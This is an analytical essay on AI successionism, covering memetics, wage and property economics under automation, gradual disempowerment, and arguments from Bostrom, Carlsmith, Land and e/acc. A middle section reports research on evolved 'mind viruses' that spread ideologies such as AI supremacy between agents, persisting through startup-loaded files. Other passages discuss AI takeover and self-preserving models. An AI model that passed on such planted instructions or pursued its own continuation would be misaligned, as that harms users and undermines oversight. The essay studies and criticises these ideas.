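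This adds a candidate for the next replicator and a way it could become independent. It also assumes that a replicator that no longer depends on its predecessor will replace it. That assumption makes sense in Cairns-Smith's theory, because clay and RNA did the same job in the same organism, but human genes and machine culture do different jobs. If machines carried all of culture, culture could continue without DNA, but people would still need DNA to have children. Whether they could keep having children would depend on who held the land, energy and other resources, and Moravec's comparison with clay does not settle who that would be.

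Culture can also overtake genes as the main force in human evolution while people remain its carriers, as in a theory by the researchers Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood. University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* reports that they think this shift is already happening, because farming methods and legal codes adapt much faster than genes.

Moravec also saw the process as only partly blind, and wrote that humans could now guide evolution towards their own goals. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that a tide of cultural change will sweep the human race away, since people who can guide the process might decide to stop it.

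### Blackmore's third replicator

Blackmore thinks that something like a takeover has happened once and is happening again. Genes produced an ape that could imitate, and imitation gave rise to memes. Memes then led people to build computers, which are producing a third replicator, digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select. She calls these replicators "temes", short for technological memes.

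She specifies that machines would have to take over all the steps of an evolutionary process, though they would not need to look like people or be conscious. In 2010 she granted that humans still did most of the varying and selecting. Her examples of change were programs that recombined old texts into new ones and search engines that chose which pages to show.

In Blackmore's account, replicators also accumulate, and Earth now has three. She suggests that people may end up as little more than energy suppliers to a larger system, as mitochondria are in cells. This would displace people without making them extinct. She leaves readers to decide whether the change is a tragedy or a beautiful story of creation.

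Moravec and Blackmore both assume that culture could eventually continue without human brains. The NESS (2009), the blog of a sceptics' society, objected that the cycle of information is incomplete without people, who give information context and use it. It also asked where the line lies between culture that needs people and culture that doesn't, and whether computer viruses had already crossed it.

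Some steps in the evolution of culture and technology depend less on people than others do. Machines have long stored and copied information without help, and language models now produce new text in huge quantities, so storage, copying and variation no longer require a human brain each time. Selection still depends more on people. A program may choose which posts appear on a social network, but if it chooses by counting clicks, what spreads still depends on what holds people's attention. Selection would not depend on people only where machines choose what other machines will read and use.

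The hardware is even further from independence. If everyone vanished tomorrow, the data centres would stop when their power failed or their parts wore out. A complete takeover would require machines that can mine, manufacture and repair. Until such machines exist, the hardware would depend on people, though this would not put people in control.

### Do people copy ideas?

Many scholars of culture reject memetics, the study of memes as replicators, for reasons that have nothing to do with machines.

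One objection to memetics is that culture has no clear units. A meme could be a whole symphony or its first four notes, and the number of copies depends on which one is counted. Blackmore replies that some memes are discrete and some are not.

Another is that people copy badly. If each retelling of a story has a 90 per cent chance of preserving a given detail, the chance that the detail survives ten retellings is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Selection cannot build on an advantage that disappears so quickly.

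The anthropologist Dan Sperber makes a different criticism, that minds often reconstruct ideas instead of copying them. *Is cultural evolution different because it is constructive?* (2014), a blog post by a defender of memetics, quotes an example from Sperber and Nicolas Claidière. A lecturer misspells a word on the board, and a student uses what she already knows to write the intended word correctly in her notes.

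The Price equation shows why this matters. The version given earlier for the simulated market assumed that offspring inherit a trait exactly. The full version has a second term:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·δ)/w̄

Here δ is the change in the trait between an original and its copy, and E is the average over the population. The first term measures selection, and the second measures what copying does to the trait. Suppose half the students' notes contain the misspelling, and other students copy these notes 10 per cent more often than the correct ones. Selection alone would raise the share of misspelled notes by 2.4 percentage points. But if half the students who copy misspelled notes correct the error, this lowers the share by 26.2 points. Misspelled notes fall from 50 to about 26 per cent, even though they had higher fitness.

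Sperber's *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) adds that one item can cause a very similar one that inherits nothing from it. One person's yawn sets off another's, for example, but nobody learns how to yawn that way. If much of culture works like this, ideas stay similar as they spread because human minds keep restoring them. Culture would then depend on human brains for stability as well as storage, and would probably change a great deal if machines took it over.

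These objections do less to weaken the claim that harmful practices can spread. Bloodletting spread whether doctors copied it exactly or worked out part of it themselves. Sperber himself describes memetics as one of several evolutionary approaches to culture, and Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, complains that both critics and advocates take the comparison with genes too literally.

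Digital copying solves the problem of fidelity, and a file has a definite beginning and end. But two files can express the same idea in different words, so the number of files is not the number of ideas. And when a language model summarizes a text, it reconstructs the idea much as the student did.

### Ideas spreading between AI agents

An August 2026 experiment lets us compare the two kinds of transmission. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas or goals that lead an AI agent to pass them on to other agents. To produce these "mind viruses", they had a language model write instructions and revise them over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best.

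In the first setting, six agents worked on a programming project. The researchers gave one of them an ideology and the goal of spreading it, but allowed it only to send messages. The ideologies were concern for whales, concern for AI welfare, the supremacy of a particular country, and AI supremacy. At the end, another model read each agent's memory file and scored its support for the ideology from 0 to 3. Only a 3 counted as infection.

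The ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideologies spread more widely. In one run, Haiku agents began writing software to interpret whale calls. Ideologies spread much less often when the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary.

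The second setting resembled the game of telephone. An infected agent exchanged messages with a fresh one, and then the software erased their conversation, leaving only the files they had written. The newly infected agents then met fresh agents, for up to ten hops.

Many of the ideologies lost their original content as agents passed them on. One about AI rights shrank to an appeal to treat the next mind as real, and one about American dominance became a remark about the agents' computer systems. The messages kept spreading just as well while their content changed. The agents reworded the ideas and blended them with their default instructions to be helpful. This resembles Sperber's account of how people reconstruct ideas, except that here language models did it.

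Some versions were still mostly intact after ten hops. A common solution was to tell each agent to copy the text word for word. Digital copying therefore answered the objection about fidelity when agents copied the text, but often not when they retold the idea.

The mind viruses also shared an odd vocabulary of resonance, protocols and consciousness. Most of it came from the usual style of the model that wrote them rather than from selection. When the researchers had the same model write new texts without any selection, most of these themes were about as common. Consciousness and persistence, counted as one theme, appeared in 96 per cent of the new texts and 99 per cent of the selected ones. However, removing the vocabulary did make the mind viruses spread somewhat less well on average.

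Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested instructions to perform an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files. Agents that saved these instructions in a file their software loaded at every start infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for agents that saved them elsewhere. An idea tends to spread exponentially when each carrier infects more than one new agent on average, which requires meeting about two new agents at the higher rate and six at the lower.

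A short warning about self-spreading ideas was enough to make agents almost completely immune, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text. Agents with work to do often did not pass the idea on. On a mock social network, none of the mind viruses spread through posts alone. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful.

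These results show that machines can pass on and alter ideas without a person reading each message. They don't show a culture that sustains itself, since people supplied the first infected agent, set the test of success and ran the computers. The researchers tuned most of their mind viruses to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which may partly explain why other models resisted them. But Sonnet 4.6 also resisted harmless mind viruses that the researchers tried to evolve against it.

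### The spread of successionist ideas

The theory can also be applied to the people who hold it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true.

He starts with the distress that AI causes. Many people who build it have heard that it could destroy humanity, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or afraid of a catastrophe. Ideas that relieve these feelings spread more easily, and successionism relieves several of them at once. If AI systems are humanity's children, their builders are heroes and becoming obsolete is a kind of parenthood. If succession is inevitable, nobody needs to feel guilty for failing to stop it.

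Kulveit thinks AI systems may add to the pressure. Chatbot characters that claim to be conscious can win attention and resources from users, which helps spread ideas about AI consciousness and human-AI partnership. The experiment with coding agents is loosely consistent with this, since concern for AI welfare spread among Haiku agents but the idea of AI supremacy did not.

This explanation is plausible but loose. Kulveit admits that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. An AI developer can also decide that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build the technology first. Distress about AI may explain why some comforting belief spreads, but not why that belief should be successionism. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI. A survey could test part of his account by checking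 whether successionism is more common among them than among outsiders who know the same arguments, but he offers no such data.

Even a complete explanation of why people believe successionism would not show that it is false. A patient who is told that her tumour is benign will be glad to believe it, and she may well be right. Kulveit calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous, but in his main argument he sets aside whether they are true, and he gives his reasons against them in an appendix.

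His account does bear on one kind of evidence, the fact that clever people believe something. By Bayes' rule, learning that a view is popular multiplies the odds that it is true by

P(popular | true) / P(popular | false)

If the view would be equally popular whether or not it is true, because it is comforting, this ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Its popularity is then not evidence for or against it, so the arguments for succession still need to be answered separately.

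One commenter objected that Kulveit could have written much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit could have pointed out that warnings of disaster attract attention, and that people who accept them have a reason to pass them on. Believing that AI threatens humanity can give people a mission and a community, and believing that humans are irreplaceable can console those who fear being surpassed. None of this makes the warnings false. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about what he calls the "doom memeplex", a set of pessimistic ideas that spread together. He added that, in his impression, explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless of the ideology. If so, such explanations weaken true beliefs as well as false ones.

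## Whether competition leaves room for humans and for what they value

Even if machines come to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, and no longer need people to pass on ideas, humans might still keep enough property and power to live as they please. Whether they do is a separate question from whether the winners, whoever they are, will be conscious, enjoy their existence and treat others kindly. Humans could die out and leave joyful machines behind, or they could keep their wealth in a world where competition had eliminated joy.

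### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do is the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its advantage is proportionally larger at some tasks than at others.

Suppose a machine can bake 50 loaves or produce 50 designs in an hour, while a person can bake one loaf or produce a tenth of a design. The machine is 50 times as good at baking and 500 times as good at design. If the person bakes for an hour, the machine can bake one loaf fewer and use the 72 seconds saved to produce one more design. The machine's owner can pay the person anything less than the value of that design and still profit.

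So the person has work, but perhaps not a living wage. What the 72 seconds are worth depends on the price of machine time. If machines are scarce and rent for $5,000 an hour, an hour of human baking could earn up to $100. But if factories can go on building and running machines for $2 an hour, competition between owners will push the rent down towards $2. Nobody will then pay a person more for an hour's work than it costs to get the same output from a machine:

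wage ≤ c × (h/m)

Here c is a machine's hourly cost, h is what a person produces in an hour, and m is what the machine produces in an hour. If c = $2 and h/m = 1/50, the hourly wage cannot exceed $0.04, so a person who worked twelve hours a day would earn at most 48 cents a day.

The person still bakes as well as before, and the labour for one loaf still costs 4 cents. But a loaf also takes flour, energy and land to grow the wheat. If machines have more profitable uses for land and energy, both can become more expensive while the wage stays at its ceiling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe this as one way people could struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy.

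The ceiling is higher in jobs where machines have less of an advantage. If a machine is only twice as productive as a person, the ceiling is $1 an hour. It also rises if chips or electricity run short, because c is then no longer constant. It doesn't apply where customers insist on a human priest, nurse or poet. But those customers are mostly human, so these jobs depend on people having money from somewhere else. People could also earn a living by serving one another, but they would still have to get food and energy from an economy in which their labour was nearly worthless.

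Rising wages would not be a sign of safety. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks steadily to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse before machines take over the last task. Cheap machine output can make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but eventually too many workers compete for too few of them.

### Living on property

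People can have income other than wages. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for views on which AI takes over many or nearly all human tasks without ending civilisation. Even those who expect almost complete automation think that people will remain in the economy as owners of capital and as consumers.

People who own assets can receive an income without competing with machines for work. Someone with $100,000 invested at 5 per cent receives $5,000 a year. At a wage of 4 cents an hour, earning that much would take 125,000 hours, or more than fourteen years of nonstop work. But many people own very little, and workers currently receive about 60 per cent of America's national income, so an economy without wages would need redistribution on a huge scale.

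Even people who own capital could end up with a shrinking share of wealth. Suppose humans and a group of AI-run firms start with equal wealth, and both earn 10 per cent a year on it. The humans spend 70 per cent of their earnings and reinvest the rest, while the firms reinvest everything. After 50 years the humans are more than four times as rich as before, but their share of the total has fallen from a half to under 4 per cent. The example assumes that no person owns the firms, which Kulveit and colleagues think could happen because some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves.

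They call this loss relative disempowerment. People live well, perhaps better than ever, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if the firms outbid people for land and energy, or if the law stopped protecting what people own.

### Gradual disempowerment

Property is worth little without courts and police to defend it. In the main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues think that such institutions protect ordinary people partly because people control them deliberately, through means such as votes and boycotts, but mostly because institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator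 depends on guards who might refuse an order.

If AI systems did the work instead, these reasons would weaken. Governments could live on taxes from AI companies, as some states live on oil revenue. Political scientists have long observed that these "rentier states" tend to be less responsive to their citizens. An automated police force would have no officers to refuse orders, and it might stop a protest before it began.

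Culture would change in a similar way. Past practices such as bloodletting could do only limited harm to their followers, because a practice that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Machines that passed on ideas without human help would remove that limit. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a small early example: "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users' posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. People still did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney entertaining.

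This could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes among firms also acts on states, which fear falling behind one another. Using one institution to restrain another might only move the problem. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would solve the problem of wages, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

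The argument is weaker if institutions can go on looking after people they don't need. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are a powerful bloc of voters, and courts protect their savings like anyone else's. Norway has received large oil revenues for decades without becoming less democratic. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions built early enough can survive income that depends little on citizens' work. But neither case comes close to a state that could do without its population. Most workers expect to retire one day, so they have a reason to treat the old well, and Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them as nurses, officials and soldiers.

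Chin and colleagues point out that people who hand over decisions can lose control of details while keeping control of a larger goal. Someone who leaves the choice of shares to a pension fund still controls her retirement plans if she can see how the fund is doing and move her money. On their account, she needs goals and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop needs enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and anyone acting for her must have goals close enough to hers.

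By this test, voting could become meaningless in a state run largely by AI. Voters could still set goals at elections, but if the laws were too complex to understand, they would not know whether the government was pursuing those goals. And if ministers signed whatever the AI systems drafted, replacing the ministers would change little.

The outcome also depends on timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans lose power. People might interrupt that progress. The first workers to lose their jobs would live in states that still needed taxpayers and soldiers, and they could vote for limits on AI or for a public stake in the companies that own it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion against such measures. They propose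 watching for early signs, such as AI systems making a growing share of major corporate decisions, but concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Owners and voters have a good chance of keeping their position if they secure it while institutions still need them, much better than if they wait.

### Instrumental succession

The argument from instrumental convergence predicts that AI systems will seek survival and resources for themselves. Estep (2026) objects in *Instrumental succession* that the argument assumes the system has a fixed final goal. Today's language models serve the passing goals of millions of users, and Estep writes that such a system contains goals "as a river contains water".

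Estep argues that the companies that build the models already pursue survival and resources on their behalf. They guard the models against theft and interference, try to stop rivals from imitating them, improve their abilities, and raise money for chips and energy. As companies hand more of this work to the models, he expects the dispositions behind it, and eventually the decisions, to pass to the models too. He compares this to a car with one set of controls for a human driver and another for a self-driving system. The system learns from everything the driver does and gradually takes over, until the driver's pedals no longer work.

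Estep answers the question of domestication differently. In this account, people could remain the breeders for a long time and then give up that control voluntarily, without any model going feral, because each step makes the next model better.

His main evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is a very large change in who does the work, but engineers still direct the model and review the results, so the figure is weaker evidence about who makes the decisions. Better evidence would be how often reviewers reject the model's work, or whether the company could manage without the model for a month.

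It is also unclear why a disposition would transfer along with a task. A bank guards its gold and tries to get more, but this doesn't make the gold care about being guarded. Unlike gold, AI models can do some of the guarding themselves, and training could make them persistent at it. But Estep himself thinks the self-preserving behaviour researchers have reported in models so far probably imitates human behaviour in the training data.

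Estep sees the transfer as more than a loss. He compares the relationship between humans and AI to that between parents and growing children. He wants people to govern the process openly and to keep merging with AI as protection against both extinction and irrelevance. He adds that a merged being need not look human or be mostly biological. Merging would therefore be poor protection for someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive.

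### Bostrom on uncompetitive values

Even if humans, or machines that share their values, stay in the competition, they might have to give up what they value to keep up with their competitors. Something similar happened when people took up farming. Skeletons from many regions suggest that early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them, but a square kilometre of farmland fed far more people, and farming spread.

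The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this worry much further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argues that evolution could keep producing ever more complex and intelligent things while eliminating everything that makes their existence worth having, and he describes two ways this might happen.

In the first, human minds run on computers and can buy mental abilities as firms buy services. A mind might first hand its arithmetic to a specialist program, then its planning and judgement. If such programs work best in combinations that contain no whole mind, whole minds will disappear. The result would be an impressive economy in which nobody was conscious and so, on many views, nobody could benefit.

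In the second, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Employers can copy digital workers, and they run fewer copies of one that spends an hour a day on jokes and music because it produces less. Bostrom suggests that people enjoy such things partly because they helped our ancestors show off their health and wit to mates and allies. An employer that could inspect a digital mind directly, or trust a certificate of its abilities, would not need such displays.

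Bostrom presents these as possibilities rather than predictions, and both depend on how much of a competitive disadvantage the valuable traits are. In the simulated market that charged agents for every token, accuracy collapsed because accurate answers tended to be long. If consciousness similarly accompanies slow or resource-intensive thinking, competition will tend to remove it. But any mind that can model itself and reason about its own thoughts may be conscious, in which case competition for intelligence would preserve consciousness. No theory of consciousness is well enough established to determine which is true.

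Pleasure is harder to defend in this way, since a mind might work just as hard without enjoying anything. Kindness is more likely to survive, because competitors of roughly equal strength might still keep promises and return favours. But people who had already lost most of their wealth and power would need kindness towards the weak.

### Carlsmith's locusts

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that human labour will not be competitive in the long run, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. Someone who hires a guard to protect her children is using the guard's labour to serve her own values. Highly competitive AI systems could likewise work for people, who would decide what to do with the proceeds. This only works if people can get AI systems to pursue the goals they are given, and Carlsmith thinks a problem would remain even then.

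One possible problem is a race that nobody wants. For example, two countries may each build a huge arsenal because the other does, although both would prefer small ones. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about cases like this, because everyone involved has a reason to agree to stop.

He worries more that some values may give the agents who hold them a competitive advantage. An optimistic assumption, which he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that well-meaning agents can copy any strategy their rivals use. If a rival wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, a kind agent could gather resources in the same way and then use them for happy lives, so its kindness would not slow it down.

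But Carlsmith gives several reasons why this might fail. A good agent may refuse to lie or steal, or may have fragile human bodies to protect. It may want time to think about what is right, while its rival moves ahead. His most extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning a whole galaxy made it 1 per cent faster at reaching the next one, the locust would burn it. The paperclip-maker wouldn't, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, and neither would the kind agent.

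A civilisation of locusts would need intelligence to build spacecraft and solve new problems. Carlsmith thinks it might therefore contain consciousness, and perhaps much variety, but he does not want to risk the future on that possibility. He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land, so even a ruthless agent might not win everywhere.

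### The cost of having other aims

A small disadvantage can matter a great deal if competition lasts long enough. Suppose two civilisations start at the same size. One cares only about growth and grows continuously at 10 per cent a year. The other spends 5 per cent of its growth on music, charity and other things that do not help it expand, so it grows at 9.5 per cent. After t years, its size relative to its rival's is

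e^(0.095t) / e^(0.10t) = e^(−0.005t)

This is 61 per cent after 100 years and 0.7 per cent after 1,000. The same gap is s = 0.005 in the selection equation.

The civilisation with other aims still grows more than 13,000-fold in the first century alone. It falls behind its rival, but this harms it only if the rival can use its greater size to take what it has.

The calculation also assumes that both can keep up this growth. Nothing could do so for 1,000 years, because at 10 per cent a year a single kilogram would grow to several times the mass of the Milky Way. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that neither reproduction nor the colonisation of space can stay exponential, since every entity takes up some room. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would reach only eight times as much space if it travelled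 for twice as long.

### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, replied to this kind of worry in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He argued that when resources are finite, acting on good values can require only a small sacrifice, and a civilisation can put off most of it until the race is over.

Suppose the two civilisations take 100 years to divide up a fixed territory, and afterwards each keeps what it has. If the second spends 5 per cent of its growth on other aims throughout, it ends up with 38 per cent of the territory instead of half. That is a loss, but not a disastrous one. The second civilisation could avoid it by pursuing only growth until the territory was full, then spending as much as it liked on music and charity. Even if the race lasted 1,000 years, the delay would be roughly one ten-millionth of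 the Sun's lifetime of about ten billion years.

Bostrom and Shulman reach different conclusions mainly because they expect different things to happen after resources have been claimed. If claims are secure, competition ends and the holders can enjoy their resources, but if rivals can keep attacking, holders become more vulnerable whenever they spend resources on anything other than defence.

How much a civilisation could safely devote to things other than defence would depend on whether attack or defence was easier. Suppose two civilisations have equal resources, and an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win. The defender can then use almost two-thirds of its resources for other things, even if its rival puts everything into weapons. If an attacker needed only equal forces, the defender could spare nothing. Carlsmith is not confident that defence will be easier in space,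 though some people are, and nobody has experience of such a war.

A patient civilisation that spends centuries behaving as if only growth mattered may produce descendants who believe it. Digital minds might avoid this by copying their values exactly, but a group that didn't check its copies would save the resources that checking takes. And if locusts really can spread faster by burning resources, a patient civilisation must either burn its share too, leaving less to enjoy later, or let them get there first.

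### Coordination and concentrated power

If unrestricted competition would destroy what people value, an obvious response is to restrict it. A treaty may be enough to stop races that nobody wants. Locusts would have no reason to sign one, so others would have to prevent anyone from creating them or stop them from growing.

Bostrom proposes a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be a democratic world government. It would not need to control everything people did. In the example above, a rule that every civilisation must spend 5 per cent of its growth on something other than growth would make the contest even. Civilisations would give up little by following the rule, but it would be hard to enforce for long enough. If nothing else limited growth, a group that evaded the rule and started at one-millionth the size of the rest would catch up in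 about 2,800 years.

An authority powerful enough to stop everyone who evades its rules would also have the power to stop anyone else. In the "dominance doctrine" that Amadori and colleagues describe, the first country or company to build superintelligent AI can easily disable its rivals' defences, and may then be able to make its rule permanent. Such a winner would be well placed to prevent ruinous competition, but it could also be a tyranny. The mechanism of gradual disempowerment would make a tyranny worse, because a world government that ran on machines would not need its citizens' taxes or obedience, and they would have no other country to flee to. Even a well-meaning authority might make its mistakes permanent by preventing learning and experiment.

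Estep is more optimistic. He suggests helping the major AI systems merge into one, with meaningful human input into its goals. He argues that an AI system without rivals would have no reason to keep expanding, because it would already be safe. This may be true of a system that expands only for safety, but it would not be true of one that sought resources for another purpose. Neither kind would have a reason to look after people just because it had no rivals.

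Narrower restrictions would concentrate less power. Governments could forbid the creation of AI agents that value growth for its own sake. Boudry and Müller's group both want a similar ban on releasing agents that copy themselves. States could jointly enforce such a ban through inspections, without a world government. But the ban has to last as long as the competition for resources does. The inspections can eventually stop if holdings become secure once the available resources have been claimed. Otherwise, someone has to keep the power to inspect everyone else permanently.

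## Whether being outcompeted would make human moral concerns obsolete

If such a ban fails and machines end up with nearly all the world's resources, people might still care about cruelty, fairness and the deaths of strangers, but their concern would have very little effect on what happens. Successionists who say that human moral concerns would then be obsolete could mean any of three things.

- Abandoned: nobody with power acts on the concern any more. Example: a fishing village's custom of feeding its widows lapses after a company buys the harbour.
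- Inapplicable: nothing remains for the concern to apply to. Example: a city still has a rule against overworking carriage horses, but it no longer has any horses.
- Mistaken: the concern was never sound. Example: teachers once thought it wrong for children to write with their left hands.

When a group is outcompeted, the only direct effect on its moral concerns is that they are abandoned. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had a law against killing that was centuries old when two Māori tribes invaded in 1835. The Moriori met and decided to keep their law. The invaders killed hundreds of them and enslaved the rest. The invaders did not follow the law, but their victory was no evidence that the Moriori had been wrong about killing.

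Extinction could also make some concerns inapplicable, such as the duty to keep promises to living people, but causing it could still violate them. Someone who burned down every library would have broken a rule against burning libraries, even though the rule would no longer have anything to apply to. Other concerns would still apply, because if the machines can suffer, or if any animals survive, there will be suffering to care about even if no one cares about it.

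### A pathogen that outcompetes its hosts

A fungal disease has driven dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians to extinction. If a similar fungus killed every human being, it would have outcompeted humanity in the plainest sense, and nobody would be left to act on human moral concerns. Yet hardly anyone considering this case would conclude that children's pain had never mattered.

If an argument concludes from the machines' victory that our moral concerns were mistaken, and it would work just as well for a victorious fungus, something is wrong with it. A successionist can reasonably answer that machines, unlike a fungus, would be intelligent and perhaps conscious. But that changes the argument, because intelligence or consciousness is now the reason for thinking well of the machines, and it would be just as good a reason if they had lost.

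### Spencer's evolutionary ethics

One could also connect winning with being right by claiming that whatever nature favours is good because nature favours it. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", came close to this. He wrote in his early book *Social Statics*, in a passage reproduced in the course notes *Darwin Unit* (2004), that "all evil results from the non-adaptation of constitution to conditions". For example, a shrub sickens in poor soil because it does not suit the soil. Spencer thought that evil "perpetually tends to disappear" because living things adapt to their conditions.

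Spencer developed the idea in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). The Spectator summarised it the following year: people call conduct good when it is relatively more evolved and bad when it is relatively less evolved. Spencer thought of highly evolved conduct as gentle, and his examples of goodness are nursing the sick, helping the unfortunate to earn a living and defending people from harm. A successionist who borrowed this theory would therefore have to show that the machines' conduct was more evolved in Spencer's sense, and a violent takeover would count against that claim.

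In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that Spencer also had to assume that life brings more pleasure than pain on the whole to show that more evolved conduct is better. On that argument, pleasure makes conduct good, and evolution is at most a sign of where to find pleasure. The sign is unreliable, since farm chickens are very numerous but many of them suffer.

### Nick Land

Unlike Spencer, the English philosopher Nick Land does not promise that evolution will lead somewhere pleasant. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, D'Ancona quotes Land's 1994 line that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and reports that technology billionaires later took up his ideas. According to Prospect, Land loathed the language of human rights and tried to debunk the idea of a common humanity on which it rests.

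Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other and the process speeds up. In his account, this process has no purpose beyond its own growth: "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He adds that people are running out of time to decide anything about it. If he is right, they will lose the chance to act on their moral concerns, but that would not make the concerns mistaken. Land himself calls the process nihilistic, and "temporary host" could also describe the victim of a fungus, so neither description is a reason to think the concerns are wrong.

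Land makes a stronger claim in a blog post that Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Theorists of instrumental convergence treat survival and resources as means to other ends. Land thinks the drives to obtain them, called "Omohundro drives" after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, "exhaust the domain of real purposes", because every final value in nature began as a means to something else and came to be pursued for its own sake. Parental love, for example, presumably evolved because it helped genes to spread.

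Even if this history is correct, it doesn't show that parents are really pursuing the spread of their genes. A couple who adopt a child love the child, and they wouldn't stop if a biologist told them they had passed on no genes. The history also gives no reason to favour growth. If every final value began as a means and grew into an end, then so did growth for its own sake, and it has no better claim than love does. Pollack reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Land's. He argues that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own goals, and he sides with "the monkeys".

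Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an openly polemical reply, charges that no reason can count against a position like Land's. The charge has some force if Land's followers dismiss every objection as the complaint of an ape. But anyone who tells people they ought to welcome the process is offering them a reason, and that reason has to withstand objections like any other.

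### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. Unlike Land, its founders present the process as something to support. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both pseudonyms, reason roughly as follows.

1. Matter that takes in energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, which is roughly energy spread out beyond use. The physicist Jeremy England proposed this idea, known as dissipative adaptation.
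2. Futures in which matter does this well are therefore far more probable.
3. Life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly effective ways of doing it.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

They add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. The first of them, known as Beff, goes further and calls himself a post-humanist because he thinks intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars.

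The argument from physics for moving faster is weak even before ethics is considered. The laws of thermodynamics determine which way a change can go, but not how fast. Graphite is more stable than diamond at ordinary pressures, yet diamonds last for billions of years. Turning energy into entropy is also a poor measure of civilisation. By a rough estimate, painting a tenth of the Sahara black would turn more extra sunlight into heat than all the energy people use, but that would not make it humanity's greatest achievement.

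The notes also appeal to the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A simple case shows what this means. Let a share x of a population grow at the rate r + s, and the rest at the rate r. The average growth rate is then r + sx, and under the selection equation it changes at the rate

s·dx/dt = s²x(1 − x)

The right side is the variance in growth rates. With s = 0.1 and equal numbers of both types, the average growth rate rises by 0.0025 per unit of time. If every member were the same, it would not rise at all. Jezos and bayeslord infer that regulation slows progress by suppressing variety. Whether or not that inference is good economics, the theorem is about fitness, not value. It applies equally to the spread of antibiotic resistance among bacteria in a hospital.

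One reader of Beff's notes imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body should return to the soil. A defender of Beff's view could reply that she will capture more energy alive than dead. But that reason for treating her disappears if she is too old or ill to contribute anything, and most people think the doctor should treat her even then.

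The notes seem to assume that more than energy matters. They try to reassure readers by predicting that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose to conscious ones, which is reassuring only if consciousness is worth having. They give no evidence for this prediction, and Bostrom fears the opposite might happen, leaving an impressive economy with nobody conscious in it. The notes also argue that humans would never have appeared if earlier species had feared evolutionary forks. But a fork produces two branches, and both can survive, as the human and chimpanzee lines have since they split millions of years ago. The example therefore supports creating new kinds of mind more than it supports replacing the old ones.

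### Huxley, Hume and Moore

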